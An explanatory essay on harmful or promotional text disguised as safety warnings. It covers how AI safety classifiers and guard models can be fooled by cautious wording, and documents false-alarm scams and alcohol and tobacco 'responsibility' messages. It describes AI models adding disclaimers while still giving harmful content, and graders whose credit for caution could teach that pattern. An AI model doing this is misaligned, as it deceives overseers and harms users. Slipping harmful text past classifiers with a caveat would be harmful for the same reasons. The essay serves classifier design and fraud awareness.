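# Promotion and harm disguised as safety warnings, and what they mean for AI safety classifiers

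## What a disguised warning is and how safety classifiers read text

A safety warning describes a danger and how to avoid it. Warnings appear on medicine bottles, ladders, cigarette packs and websites, and most are genuine. But some texts, which can be called "inverted warnings", have the form of a safety warning and serve to promote or to harm. They sell a product, set up a fraud, or pass on harmful advice behind a few words of caution.

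Advertisers and fraudsters wrote disguised warnings well before language models could. These warnings now concern AI developers too, because they rely on safety classifiers, which are automatic systems that separate harmful text from acceptable text. A classifier that treats cautious wording as a sign of safety will let disguised warnings through, while one that treats mentions of danger as a sign of harm will block honest warnings.

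### What an honest warning does

Researchers on product labels largely agree on what a warning contains. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, list four parts: a signal word such as DANGER or CAUTION, which attracts attention and indicates how serious the hazard is; the hazard itself; the consequences of exposure; and instructions for avoiding the hazard. Popova, Massey and Giordano (2024), in *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, let the hazard and its consequences count as one part. Researchers still build test messages this way. In *This needs to be told to everyone*, an online experiment on alcohol and breast cancer, each message had a signal word, the risk, one harm that results from the cancer, and a step toward drinking less.

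The form of a warning affects readers whether or not its content is true. Wogalter and colleagues report that adding a signal word increases the danger people perceive, and that more explicit warnings are associated with a stronger intention to act carefully. Someone writing a false warning can use the same techniques.

A person who gives a warning also appears to be on the reader's side. The philosopher Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, says that to warn people is either to tell them that something is the case (the bull is about to charge) or to tell them to do something about it, and that both concern what is or is not in their interest. Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, makes a similar claim about moral advice, which she classes as a "hearer-first directive": the adviser guides the hearer for the hearer's own sake. An insincere warning gives the same impression. On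 Searle's account, speakers who state or request something express a belief or a wish even when they do not have it.

According to *Deception in marketing*, manufacturers worry that warnings will reduce their sales because shoppers may think a rival product with a weaker label is safer. A reader who knows this has some further reason to believe a seller that warns anyway, since the seller seems to be speaking against its own interest.

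### Form and function

A warning's form is the set of features that make a text look like a warning, such as alarm words, cautions, disclaimers and an official tone. Its function is what the text is designed to lead or enable readers to do when they follow it.

Searle borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that shows how two texts with the same words can have different functions. A man shops in a supermarket with a list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical, but the man was supposed to buy what was on his list, while the detective was supposed to record what the man bought. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can fix the error by changing the word. But if the man was supposed to buy bacon, changing his shopping list would not fix his mistake. A comparable check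 for a warning is to ask what happens to a reader who follows its advice.

Linguists distinguish between a sentence's literal meaning, the act a speaker performs by uttering it, and the result it may bring about. The University of Edinburgh's short course text *Language as action* gives the example "The final exam is tomorrow", which might serve as a reminder and lead a student to spend the evening studying. An inverted warning can fully qualify as an act of warning. It differs from other warnings in the result its writer intends, so sorting texts into warnings, advertisements and threats would not be enough to find it.

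### Three varieties

Researchers study different kinds of inverted warning under separate names. Computer security specialists write about scareware and virus hoaxes. Marketing researchers study two-sided messages, which include some drawbacks of what they promote, and masked marketing. *Covert Marketing Unmasked* uses the latter term for promotion that hides its source, for instance behind actors who pose as ordinary people. None of these categories quite matches the inverted warning. For example, an advertisement presented as a caution isn't masked marketing if it prominently displays the advertiser's brand name.

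One kind of disguised warning invents a danger and harms people who follow its advice. A made-up example is "WARNING: Moon dust has settled on your umbrella and will make it collapse. Buy Moon Dust Remover today." This has all four parts of a warning, but the hazard is fictitious and the reader loses money by following the instruction. False-alarm scams work this way, as does scareware, which reports infections that a computer does not have and sells the cure.

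Another kind of disguised warning advertises a product by presenting praise as a hazard, as in "CAUTION: Our marmalade may make you late for work, because nobody stops at one slice." In a real case from 2017, the e-cigarette maker blu ran magazine advertisements with a large box at the top that read "IMPORTANT: Contains flavor". The box copied the format and position of a nicotine warning that US law was about to require, while the genuine warning appeared in smaller print at the bottom. Ohio State University's *Fake warnings on e-cigarette ads distract kids from truth* (2019) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 775 boys aged 12 to 19 to see e-cigarette advertisements with or without such a box. Of those who saw the blu advertisements, 27% named the fake warning as the most memorable part, and about 19% could repeat it. They were also less likely to recall the real warning than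 boys who saw other e-cigarette advertisements. The advertisements differed in more than the box, and the results concern memory rather than purchases, but they suggest that the borrowed format drew attention away from the genuine warning.

It can be hard to tell an honest caution from a promotional one. Responsibility messages, which urge moderate or careful use of the advertised product, are one borderline case. Another is a warning that the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds proposed in a 2011 petition to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As Popova and colleagues recount, smokeless tobacco carried the warning that it was not a safe alternative to cigarettes. The company wanted to replace this with a statement that no tobacco product is safe but that this one presents substantially lower risks than cigarettes. The FDA refused, saying that the existing warning was factual and that there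 was too little evidence that the new one would improve public understanding. The proposed text would have kept the word WARNING and might have been true, but its main message was favourable to the product.

Researchers who count warnings in advertisements have to make similar decisions. *The Trend of Voluntary Warnings in Electronic Nicotine Delivery System Magazine Advertisements* counted a line as a warning only if it described the health risks of nicotine or stated that nicotine is addictive. That excluded lines in earlier blu advertisements stating that the product was not a smoking-cessation aid and was not for minors. Those lines named no risk, and some of the wording could have made the company look trustworthy.

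In the remaining variety, someone attaches a caution to harmful advice: "Spoiling a surprise party is unkind, and you should never do it. To spoil one, ring the guest of honour at noon and read out the guest list." The caution may be true, but it doesn't change what the rest of the text enables the reader to do. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Performative Safety" when it occurs in the written-out reasoning of AI models, and defines it as adding a disclaimer or warning while still providing harmful content. Sentences had to be labelled in context, because a remark that an activity is illegal counts as acknowledging risk if the model then refuses, but as performative safety if the model goes on to help.

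### When function, intent and effect come apart

An honest warning can also do harm by accident, but that does not make it an inverted warning. Popova and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which adults in US states with legal recreational cannabis chose between hypothetical products with different labels. One label paired a picture with the words "Drive High: Get a DUI" (a charge of driving under the influence). People who did not currently use cannabis were more likely to choose products with this warning than products with none. The researchers suggested that the picture was a novelty, or was not graphic enough to put anyone off. The label was designed to discourage drugged driving, and its unwelcome effect was unintended.

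The opposite case is a harmful text from a well-meaning sender. In 2002 an email claimed that jdbgmgr.exe, a Windows file with a teddy-bear icon, was a virus and urged users to delete it. The file was a legitimate part of Windows. People who forwarded the email in good faith intended to protect their friends, but the function of the text was to make readers damage their own systems. The effect was mostly slight, because only some Java developers needed the file.

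Function is the most practical of the three for judging a text on its own. A reader or a machine seldom knows what the writer intended and cannot observe what later readers will do, but can examine what the text recommends and whether the danger is real. Checking the danger may require outside knowledge, since nothing in the wording of the 2002 email showed that the file was harmless.

### How safety classifiers learn

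A safety classifier is an automatic system that labels text as harmful or acceptable. A guard model is a safety classifier that checks users' requests to a language model or the model's answers. The usual design, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), is a model that reads a prompt, and optionally a response, and returns a verdict based on a list of hazards.

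Guard models learn from a large number of texts that people or other models have labelled harmful or acceptable. Training adjusts the guard until its verdicts match those labels. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that the training data for WildGuard, a widely used open guard, comprised 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes classifiers trained this way as inferring their decision boundary indirectly, which means they can learn shortcuts. If nearly every training text with a disclaimer is labelled "acceptable", a guard can reduce its errors by treating disclaimers as evidence of safety, whatever comes after them.

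In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) found that their own guard took a related shortcut. Their first training set held 144,721 unsafe responses, and all but 3,122 were harmful from the first token (a word or piece of a word). A guard could therefore do well on such data by judging the request and ignoring the answer. When they tested their guard on pairs made up of a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. This shortcut involved the request rather than cautious wording, but it shows how a guard can match its labels for the wrong reason.

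Developers can write labelling rules that counter these disguises. Lenin and colleagues label a response by its content alone. If a model declines and then gives the procedure anyway, the response is unsafe, and the harm starts where the procedure starts. For the earlier *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which checks requests, the developers put the same framings, such as role-play or an educational pretext, on harmful and harmless examples so that the framing carried no information about the label.

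An LLM judge is a large language model that grades whether a text is safe, usually as part of an evaluation. It gets its task from written instructions and applies what it learned in its general training, which may include labelled examples of harm. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) instructs its judge to mark an answer as "complied" if it gives usable harmful help, "even if partial or caveated". A judge that follows this rule will mark such an answer as "complied" even if it includes a warning, but whether judges follow such rules must be tested.

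Some newer guards also work from a written policy that the developer supplies at the time of use, so the developer can describe the function of content directly. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, has a rule of this kind for harmful promotion. The image must promote something substantively harmful or deceptive, and its presentation must contribute to the promotion. Attractive design is not enough, and ordinary legitimate advertising is exempt. However, OpenAI concedes in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform its policy-reading model.

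Refusal training changes the language model itself. Developers train the model on examples of the desired responses, or reward it for giving them, until it declines harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional aim as a refusal boundary, where the model either complies fully or refuses outright depending on the user's intent. The model has to guess that intent from the prompt, so an innocent-looking prompt can get full compliance. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to judging the answer instead. The company's own summary, also titled *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, describes training that penalizes answers that violate safety policy, more heavily for worse violations, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. This method depends heavily on how the answers are graded. If the grader gave credit for cautious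 wording, the model would learn to add cautions to harmful answers.

### Missed harms and false flags

A safety classifier can make two kinds of error. It can pass harmful text, which is a missed harm, or flag harmless text, which is a false flag. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 texts, of which 50 are harmful. It catches 40 of these and also flags 38 of the 950 harmless ones. It has missed 20% of the harmful texts and flagged only 4% of the harmless ones, yet almost half of its 78 flags are wrong. Making the classifier stricter would usually reduce missed harms but increase false flags, so both rates are needed to judge it.

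Honest safety information is prone to false flags because it has to name the danger. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds, where harmful and harmless answers use many of the same words. They also found guards reacting to "crack" as the name of a pastry and "coke" as a drink. Whether a classifier has missed harm depends on what its policy forbids. The marmalade advertisement is an inverted warning, but a guard that passes it has made no error if its policy permits ordinary advertising.

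The table shows what two crude shortcuts would do to three texts.

| Text | Correct verdict | If cautious wording counts as safe | If danger words count as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | Acceptable | Acceptable | False flag |
| Harmful advice with a caution | Harmful | Missed harm | Harmful |
| The same advice without the caution | Harmful | Harmful | Missed harm, if the advice itself is mildly worded |

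Each shortcut gives some correct verdicts, so a good score on honest warnings alone, or on harmful advice alone, does not show whether a classifier responds to a text's form or its function. Testing it on a matched pair can show this, because the two texts differ only in form or only in function, and any change in verdict must come from that difference. This applies to guard models, LLM judges and refusal-trained models.

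## Complaint records on scams that open with a false alarm

False-alarm scams have left more official records than other kinds of inverted warning because their victims lose money and some complain. Two US agencies collect these complaints, and a British trade body compiles cases from banks. The records describe in detail how the scams work and show roughly how much they cost. They are weaker evidence of how much the warning itself persuades people.

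### From invented danger to lost savings

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asks the public to report fraud and looks for patterns in the reports. Its *False alarm, real scam* (2025) describes how scammers take large sums from people aged 60 and over.

The scam opens with a false story about a danger. A scammer posing as a bank or Amazon employee may say that someone is using the victim's account. One posing as a government officer may claim that criminals have used the victim's Social Security number to smuggle drugs or launder money. Or a fake Microsoft or Apple security alert may appear on the victim's screen with a number to call.

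Whoever answers that number, or made the original call, then offers to help and may bring in other supposed helpers. A fake Microsoft alert can lead to a fake technician, who transfers the victim to someone posing as an FTC employee to deal with a fake identity theft. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a supposed bank employee says that someone has bought firearms with the customer's details, then brings in a supposed police officer, who seems to the victim to confirm the story.

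Finally, the helper tells the victim to move money, supposedly to protect it, to clear the victim's name or to help catch the criminals. Among older people who reported losing $10,000 or more in 2024, 33% paid in cryptocurrency, 20% by bank transfer and 16% in cash. Some handed cash or gold to couriers.

Most of these scams happen by phone. About 41% of those high-loss cases began with a call, 15% with an online advertisement or pop-up, and 13% with an email. But the FTC found that scammers who start in other ways also try to get the victim on the phone. A call makes the victim more frightened and rushed, and keeps them from talking to a calmer friend or relative.

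According to Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* (2026), scammers may also say that the victim's own bank is involved in the fraud, and coach the victim to lie if staff ask about a payment. A victim who believes this will probably take the bank's genuine safety questions as a further sign of danger.

Lloyds describes an 85-year-old customer it calls Helen. A caller claiming to be from the police told her that they had arrested someone with a copy of her card, and that she must not contact her bank or talk to anyone. He persuaded her to buy gold bars, supposedly because they carried evidence. He said the money she was spending was not hers, because the police were holding and insuring her savings. A man she believed was an undercover officer collected the gold. She made eight purchases over five months and lost £188,000.

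### Why caution does not protect the victim

A scam that opens with a false alarm needs a target who cares about the safety of their money and will act on a warning. Cautious people like this are poor targets for most scams. The alarm raises a fear that many people already have. The FTC cites a 2023 Gallup poll in which the crime Americans most often worried about was identity theft, followed by being tricked into sending money or giving access to an account.

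Genuine alerts have also taught people to respond. "People are accustomed to getting texts from banks to prevent fraud," the FTC researcher Emma Fletcher says in AARP's *Is That a Real Fraud Alert from Your Bank or a Scam?* Some fake texts ask whether the recipient has just made a large purchase. Fletcher notes that many people would reply "no" by reflex, and then someone claiming to be from the bank calls them. A fake alert can match a genuine one word for word, so its wording is a poor guide for both people and classifiers.

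In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, published a description of a recorded scam call in which an automated voice claims to represent the security system of a cryptocurrency exchange. The voice reports a request to change the listener's password and asks listeners to press a key if they did not make the request. Hardly anyone who gets this call will have made one, so listeners who answer honestly and carefully will press the key, which takes them to the next stage of the scam.

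A false alarm also changes what the victim thinks the payment is for. The FTC found that when people believe they are fixing a problem rather than sending money to a stranger, their losses are often limited only by how much money they have available. Someone buying a fake product expects to pay only its price, while someone who believes that thieves are emptying an account has a reason to move everything in it.

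In other cases the victim never knowingly pays anyone. The FBI describes fake bank messages with a link that customers believe will let them report fraud or block further transactions. When customers try to protect their accounts by entering their login details, the criminals use those details to get into the real account, wire the money out and often change the password.

Caution can still protect people who check the story independently. AARP describes Molly Sinclair, a Pittsburgh resident who received two alarming messages in the name of banks she used, one with a link and the other with a phone number. She was worried enough to check her account, but she went directly to her bank's website, where she first saw a notice about fake texts like hers. The FTC likewise recommends contacting the organisation through a number or website you already know to be real.

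### Copied bank alerts and six-figure losses

In June 2023 the FTC published an analysis of text message scams. Its staff read a random sample of 1,000 reports from 2022 and sorted them by type. Texts imitating bank fraud alerts were the most common type in the sample. Together with four other types, including fake Amazon security alerts, they made up over 40% of the sample. The margin of error for each type was plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. Since the five types averaged little more than 8% each, their exact order is uncertain.

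The growth in bank impersonation is clearer. Reports of texts impersonating banks rose from 1,355 in 2019 to 25,725 in 2022, with the sharpest increase in 2021. Reports of all text scams rose only from about 137,000 to 330,000 over the same period, so a general increase in complaints about texts cannot explain most of the change. The median reported loss to fake bank alerts was $3,000 in 2022, compared with $1,000 for all text scams.

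The FTC's August 2025 analysis covers impersonation of businesses and government agencies by any means of contact. Reports of losing $10,000 or more from people aged 60 and over rose every year, from 1,790 in 2020 to 8,269 in 2024. According to the FTC's press release, the combined losses of those who lost more than $100,000 grew from $55 million to $445 million. Reports of losses that large rose nearly sevenfold and the amount lost about eightfold, so most of the growth came from additional cases rather than larger losses per case.

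In 2024, older adults were more than twice as likely as younger adults to report losing $10,000 or more, and three times as likely to report losing over $100,000, after adjusting for the size of each age group. This doesn't show that older adults are easier to deceive, because they often have more savings to lose and the comparison leaves out people who ignored the scam or lost a smaller sum.

### Losses in 2025 and 2026

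In the US, the FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of impersonation scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than in 2024. In June 2026 the FTC said that some of the costliest scams began with a fake security alert, often in the name of a bank. Reports of government impersonation rose by 40%, partly because of texts about unpaid road tolls. Those texts threaten a penalty unless the reader pays, so they are closer to a false bill than to a false offer of protection.

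The FBI runs a separate complaint centre for internet crime, IC3. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 47,794 complaints about fake technical or customer support, with losses of $2.1 billion. People aged 60 and over lost almost half of that. Government impersonation brought 32,424 complaints, compared with 17,367 in 2024 according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The FBI also received about 725 complaints of scams in which couriers collect gold or cash, with losses of $311.8 million, an average of about $430,000 per complaint.

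British figures have moved in the opposite direction. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) has a category for cases in which criminals pose as police or bank staff, often to persuade people to move money to a "safe account". These cases fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, and losses fell from £137.3 million to £55.5 million. The average loss per case roughly doubled, from about £4,700 to £9,200.

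| Source and category | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC: business impersonation | $866 million | Nearly $1 billion |
| FTC: government impersonation | $789 million | About $920 million |
| FBI: fake technical or customer support, victims aged 60 and over | $982 million | $1.04 billion |
| FBI: government impersonation, all ages | $406 million | $798 million |
| UK Finance: police or bank impersonation | £67.9 million | £55.5 million |

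UK Finance thinks public education probably caused the fall, including advertising campaigns and the warnings that banks show customers as they make a payment. If so, genuine warnings have helped people resist false ones. But UK Finance represents the banks that run these measures, and its report includes no test of whether they work. Criminals may also have turned to other methods, since losses to investment, purchase and romance scams all reached record levels in 2025.

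The decline may already have ended. Lloyds reports that police and bank impersonation cases among its customers rose by 4% in the year to June 2026, and were 18% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. These figures come from a single banking group, so they may not hold for the whole country.

### Recovery scams

Recovery scammers buy lists of people who have already lost money to fraud, according to Military Consumer, a US government site. They pose as a government agency, a consumer group or a law firm, and offer to get the money back. Then they ask for a "retainer" or "processing fee", or for the bank details they supposedly need to pay the refund.

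Many of these scammers impersonate the agencies that fight fraud. In one version that the FTC describes, an "FTC agent" sends photographs of an employee ID and a badge. In another, callers from an invented "Refund Department" use the names of real FTC employees and target people who lost money to tech support scams. Someone who fell for a false virus alert can thus be deceived again by a fake refund offer.

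Scammers have also joined victims' support groups. The FBI (2025) found some posing as fellow victims on social media and referring people to the "Chief Director" of IC3, an invented official who claimed to have already recovered the lost funds. The FBI received more than 100 reports of people impersonating IC3 between December 2023 and February 2025.

An FBI notice from July 2026 describes two newer methods. In one, a victim who realises what is happening threatens to report the scammers to the FBI, and a fake agent later contacts the victim with a link for updating the report. In the other, an AI-generated video shows a senior FBI leader encouraging victims to file complaints on a fake copy of the IC3 website. The form asks for the visitor's name, contact details, type of scam and estimated loss, all of which would help someone plan a second fraud. The FBI says such tactics give victims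 "a false sense of safety and security".

Recovery scams target people who really have lost money to fraud, so checking whether the danger is real would not expose this kind of inverted warning. The advice to report the fraud is also good. The deception is in the remedy, so a reader or a classifier has to identify who will receive the fee or the information.

The cryptocurrency chapter of the FBI's annual report counts 10,516 complaints of recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. That sum may include money that victims lost in the original fraud, so it could be far more than the recovery scammers took.

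### What complaints leave out

A 2021 study cited by the FTC, K. B. Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, found that only 4.8% of people who had experienced such fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. True losses are therefore higher than reported losses, but multiplying reported losses by twenty would not give a sound estimate, because people who lose their savings may be more likely to complain than people who lose $50. Publicity could also lead more victims to complain, and the increase could be mistaken for growth in the scam itself.

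British records probably miss fewer victims. Banks returned 80% of the money customers lost to police and bank impersonation in 2025, so customers had good reason to report it. But UK Finance counts only cases where money was lost, and it counts accounts rather than people.

No source counts the false alarms that people ignore. Some people who report a scam to the FTC have lost nothing. According to the FTC, 38% of people who reported a fraud in 2024 said they had lost money, up from 27% in 2023, but these percentages leave out anyone who deleted a fake alert without reporting it. The number of unreported alerts may be large, since a single phone company, which the FCC moved to fine $4.5 million in April 2026, had let through tens of thousands of fake bank calls. Calculating how often the scam succeeds would require knowing how many people receive an alert and how many act on it.

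The official categories don't match the false-alarm scam either, because agencies sort complaints largely by whom the criminal pretends to be. The FBI's "tech support" category covers anyone posing as technical or customer support, whether or not the scam began with a warning. Agencies' totals also overlap, as AARP points out for the FBI and the FTC, so adding them would count some losses twice.

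Published totals can change as well. In November 2025, the FBI reported more than 5,100 complaints of account takeover since January, with losses above $262 million. Its annual report for the whole year gives about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses. The FBI cautions that crime types and losses may change as its analysts review complaints.

None of these records compares a false-alarm scam with a similar scam without the alarm, which is the most serious gap for judging the effect of a warning's form. The $3,000 median for copied bank alerts may be high because of the warning, or because a criminal with access to a bank account can take more than a criminal with a card number. Scams without an alarm can also cause large losses. In UK Finance's 2025 figures, investment scams, which attract people with promised profits, cost about £14,900 per case, compared with £9,200 for police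 and bank impersonation and about £670 for purchase scams. These frauds differ in their victims, duration and sums at stake, as well as in how they open.

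## Content analyses and surveys of cautions in advertising

Advertisements are easier to sample fairly than scams. Researchers can collect every advertisement that ran in a set of magazines and read the cautions in them, whereas complaint records cover only the scams that somebody reported. Most of this research concerns alcohol and tobacco, and much of it predates AI-written text. It is still useful to people who build classifiers, because the researchers had to decide whether a line that looked like a caution advised caution or promoted the product.

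### "Drink responsibly" in 1,795 advertisements

*Defining strategies for promoting product through 'drink responsibly' messages in magazine ads* (Smith, Cukier and Jernigan, 2014) is the largest study of responsibility messages. It covers all 1,795 advertisements for beer, spirits and alcopops (sweet, ready-to-drink alcoholic drinks) that ran in national US newsstand magazines from 2008 to 2010. Neither federal rules nor the industry's voluntary codes required a responsibility message, but 1,555 of the advertisements (87%) had one. When an advertisement had both a message and a slogan, the message was in smaller type than the slogan 95% of the time (Medical Xpress, 2014).

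The researchers found 197 different messages and classed 174 of them (88%) as promoting the product. None defined responsible drinking, recommended not drinking, or connected its caution to what people were doing in the advertisement. Silverstein (2014), in *They Say ‘Drink Responsibly,’ But What Does It Mean?*, describes a Hennessy cognac advertisement with the slogan "Flaunt Your Taste" and, at the bottom, "Please Flaunt Responsibly". That advice gives no limit to keep to and no situation to avoid. US guidelines at the time were more specific, defining moderate drinking as up to one drink a day for women and two for men.

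Smith and colleagues sorted the promotional content into five strategies. The table gives a real example of each, from Silverstein's article or Truth in Advertising's *Study Says ‘Drink Responsibly’ Messages Fall Terribly Short*. The examples were matched to strategies by their wording, not by the coders' own classifications.

| Strategy | Message | What it adds to the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | "Enjoy Stoli Responsibly" (Stolichnaya vodka) | The brand name |
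| Consumption information | "Handcrafted to be savored responsibly" (Tito's vodka) | A way to drink it: slowly, for the taste |
| Product qualities | "Amarula is a rare find. Appreciate it accordingly." (Amarula Cream) | A claim that the drink is special |
| Product promise | "Relax Responsibly" (Corona beer) | An effect the drinker can expect |
| Qualities of the drinker | "Be a champion. Drink responsibly." (Crown Royal whisky) | A flattering picture of the customer |

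Some messages fit more than one strategy. For example, "handcrafted" also praises the vodka. Even a plain message can contain a promise. *Visual Attention to Alcohol Cues and Responsible Drinking Statements Within Alcohol Advertisements* cites "enjoy responsibly" as an example of a promise about the product's effect.

### How the coders identified promotion

Smith and colleagues looked for promotional elements in the responsibility message itself, not in the surrounding picture or slogan, and based their five categories on what they found. A coder can therefore label a caution's function without knowing what the advertiser intended, by checking how the message describes the product or its drinkers and whether it includes any information about avoiding harm.

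The same researchers describe their wider coding method in a companion paper on the same advertisements, *Regulating Alcohol Advertising* (2014). They spent nine months on the coding rules and revised them 15 times, testing each version on ten advertisements. Two coders then tested the final rules on ten more and agreed at least 90% of the time on every variable. A single coder labelled the full set, then recoded 40 advertisements to check for drift, and the two rounds matched 90% to 100% of the time. These checks covered variables such as whether an advertisement had a responsibility message and how prominent that message was. They do not show how often two people would agree that a message is promotional, which takes more judgement.

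The 88% figure also depends on two choices. It is a share of distinct messages, so a plain "Please drink responsibly" counts once however many advertisements used it. Naming the product also counts as one of the five promotional strategies, so a stricter rule that required praise or a promise would have given a lower figure. Anyone using this scheme to label training data for a classifier could record the five strategies separately, since a brand name is much weaker evidence of promotion than "Be a champion".

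The same advertisements look different in the companion paper, where coders applied rules about explicit content. The researchers checked all 1,795 against federal regulations and industry codes, reading each rule literally, and found only 52 (3%) that broke any. Under the spirits industry's code, for instance, advertising should not suggest that drinking brings athletic or social success. Truth in Advertising thought that "Be a champion" appeared to ignore this, but most of the advertisements only implied such associations. A classifier with an equally literal policy would probably pass them too.

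None of this proves why companies write the messages as they do, though it is stronger evidence of what the messages contain. The Distilled Spirits Council, which represents US liquor companies, told Truth in Advertising that the messages remind consumers to drink in moderation and are "just one aspect" of its commitment to social responsibility. It credited its programmes with reducing underage drinking and drunk driving. A student whom Silverstein interviewed suggested that the messages are vague because nobody can argue with "drink responsibly", whereas a more specific message would invite criticism for whatever it left out. DeJong, Atkin and Wallack had already criticised brewers' moderation commercials for using themes and images similar to those of their ordinary brand advertising.

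### What the public thinks the messages mean

Coders read cautions more closely than most people do, so their judgements may not match how the public understands a message. For *Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?*, Jones, Hall and Kypri (2017) interviewed 180 Australians aged 16 and over in two shopping districts about six slogans, and showed four video advertisements to another 480 people online. Several of the slogans and videos came from DrinkWise, an organisation that the alcohol industry set up and funds. For comparison, they included a New South Wales government campaign, "Know when to say when".

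The most disputed DrinkWise campaign was "How to drink properly", in which a suave cartoon character resembling James Bond tells viewers not to drink "like an amateur". Interviewers in the shopping districts showed people a still from it and asked them to choose all the meanings of "properly" that applied. Knowing your limits was chosen by 52%, but 24% chose looking cool when you drink, 21% chose drinking the right kind of alcohol, and only 16% chose staying sober. People with a diploma or degree were more likely than others to choose looking cool (32% against 13%).

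The online group described the video's main message in their own words, and far fewer mentioned style. 4% said the message was about being classy or sophisticated, and 3% said it was to drink more. The true figure for "looking cool" may lie between the two groups' results, because a list of options can suggest meanings that people would not have thought of, and a question about the main message can miss secondary ones.

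Jones and colleagues conclude that people clearly understood the government campaign as a warning but found the industry campaigns ambiguous. Their figures only partly support this. The most common message people saw in both the government video (52%) and the industry video "How to drink properly" (46%) was to know when to stop, and others thought the industry video's message was to drink in moderation. The contrast is clearer for a Budweiser advertisement about a dog whose owner stays out after a night of drinking. In that advertisement, 36% saw a message against drink-driving and 28% saw one about friendship, and half of the second group did not mention alcohol.

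The survey also asked whether each video would change people's behaviour. "How to drink properly" scored lowest, at 23%, but the highest-scoring video, at 40%, was also from DrinkWise. That video showed a boy fetching a beer for his father, with the line "Kids absorb your drinking". People are poor at predicting their own behaviour, so these figures are weak evidence about actual drinking. They suggest that a caution can be useful even when the industry sponsors it, and that a classifier should assess the message itself rather than rely on the sponsor's identity.

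Vagueness is not a reliable sign of promotion either, because advertisements meant to reduce harm from drinking can also be vague. *Alcohol harm reduction advertisements* (2017), a content analysis, found that a third of such advertisements urged people to behave responsibly or avoid getting drunk, often without clearly defining these terms, and that few mentioned official drinking guidelines. Industry messages differ from these more in what they add about the product than in what they omit.

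The two coders who sorted the open-ended answers in the first survey agreed so poorly that the team brought in two more, discussed the differences and rewrote the coding guide. Agreement rose above 99% in both surveys once each code had a clear definition. Developers who ask people to label the function of a text should expect a similar problem, and may be able to solve it the same way.

### Cautions in online advertising

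Recent studies of online marketing mostly examine whether a caution is present and how noticeable it is. *Electronic Nicotine Delivery System Advertisement Trends After US Federal Policy Changes* (2025) covers 614 advertisements, 83% of them mobile or online, for three e-cigarette brands that the FDA had authorised. About 12% had no nicotine warning, and in another 14% the warning took up less than an eighth of the advertisement's space. The warning was missing from 53 of 56 NJOY advertisements but only 14 of 483 for Vuse.

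Gambling cautions have similar problems. *Regulatory Whack-a-mole* (2026), a review of marketing restrictions, describes a 2016 scan of 30 Australian betting websites, which found that offers such as bonuses rarely came with a harm-prevention message. When they did, the message was often buried in complicated terms and conditions. In the German focus groups of *‘Out of sight, out of mind’* (2026), a participant recalled 20-second lottery radio advertisements with about two seconds of warning at the end. The warnings in these examples are weak or missing rather than inverted, because they do not promote anything themselves.

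British gambling slogans such as "When the fun stops, stop" resemble "drink responsibly". *Affected others’ perspectives on the burden, drivers, and prevention of gambling-related harms* (2026) criticises such industry messages for stressing personal responsibility, and cites research that found them ineffective at reducing harmful gambling. The slogan gives an instruction, but it also presents gambling as fun until some point that the gambler has to identify.

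Companies can also promote themselves on social media by talking about responsibility. *Corporate social responsibility, policy framing and strategic marketing* (2024) examined posts on X by the alcohol industry in Uganda and found 333 that presented the industry as a responsible corporate citizen. Many described campaigns for responsible drinking, but the companies did not clearly define the term, and one post called it "largely a subjective matter".

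A true warning can also appear beside claims that weaken it. *Nicotine Analogues in Oral Pouch Products and Associated Marketing Claims* (2026) looked at five brands of pouches containing substances chemically similar to nicotine. Four warned of addiction, and three of those also described their pouches as nicotine free. Sett warned of addiction while claiming to be less addictive than nicotine products, and the researchers detected traces of nicotine in all its pouches. A classifier that read only the warning would miss the conflicting claims. To judge what the whole text encourages people to do, a classifier would have to weigh the warning against the claims and check some of the claims against laboratory results.

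### Smoking-prevention campaigns by tobacco companies

Besides adding cautions to their advertisements, tobacco companies have run whole campaigns against youth smoking. In 1998 Philip Morris launched US television advertisements with the slogans "Think. Don't smoke." for young people and "Talk. They'll listen." for parents. The advertisements looked like public health messages and did not show a product for sale.

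Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, concluded from internal documents released through lawsuits that tobacco companies started youth smoking prevention programmes in the 1980s to forestall legislation, and later used them to fight taxes, smoking bans and marketing restrictions around the world. The programmes presented smoking as an adult choice and did not discuss its health dangers or how advertising encourages it. A 1991 Philip Morris memo, quoted by Donovan, Jalleh and Carter (2006) in *Tobacco Industry Smoking Prevention Advertisements' Impact on Youth Motivation for Smoking*, listed fewer laws restricting sales and marketing, "passage of legislation favorable to the industry", and more support from business, parent and teacher groups as measures of success, but did not list a fall in youth smoking.

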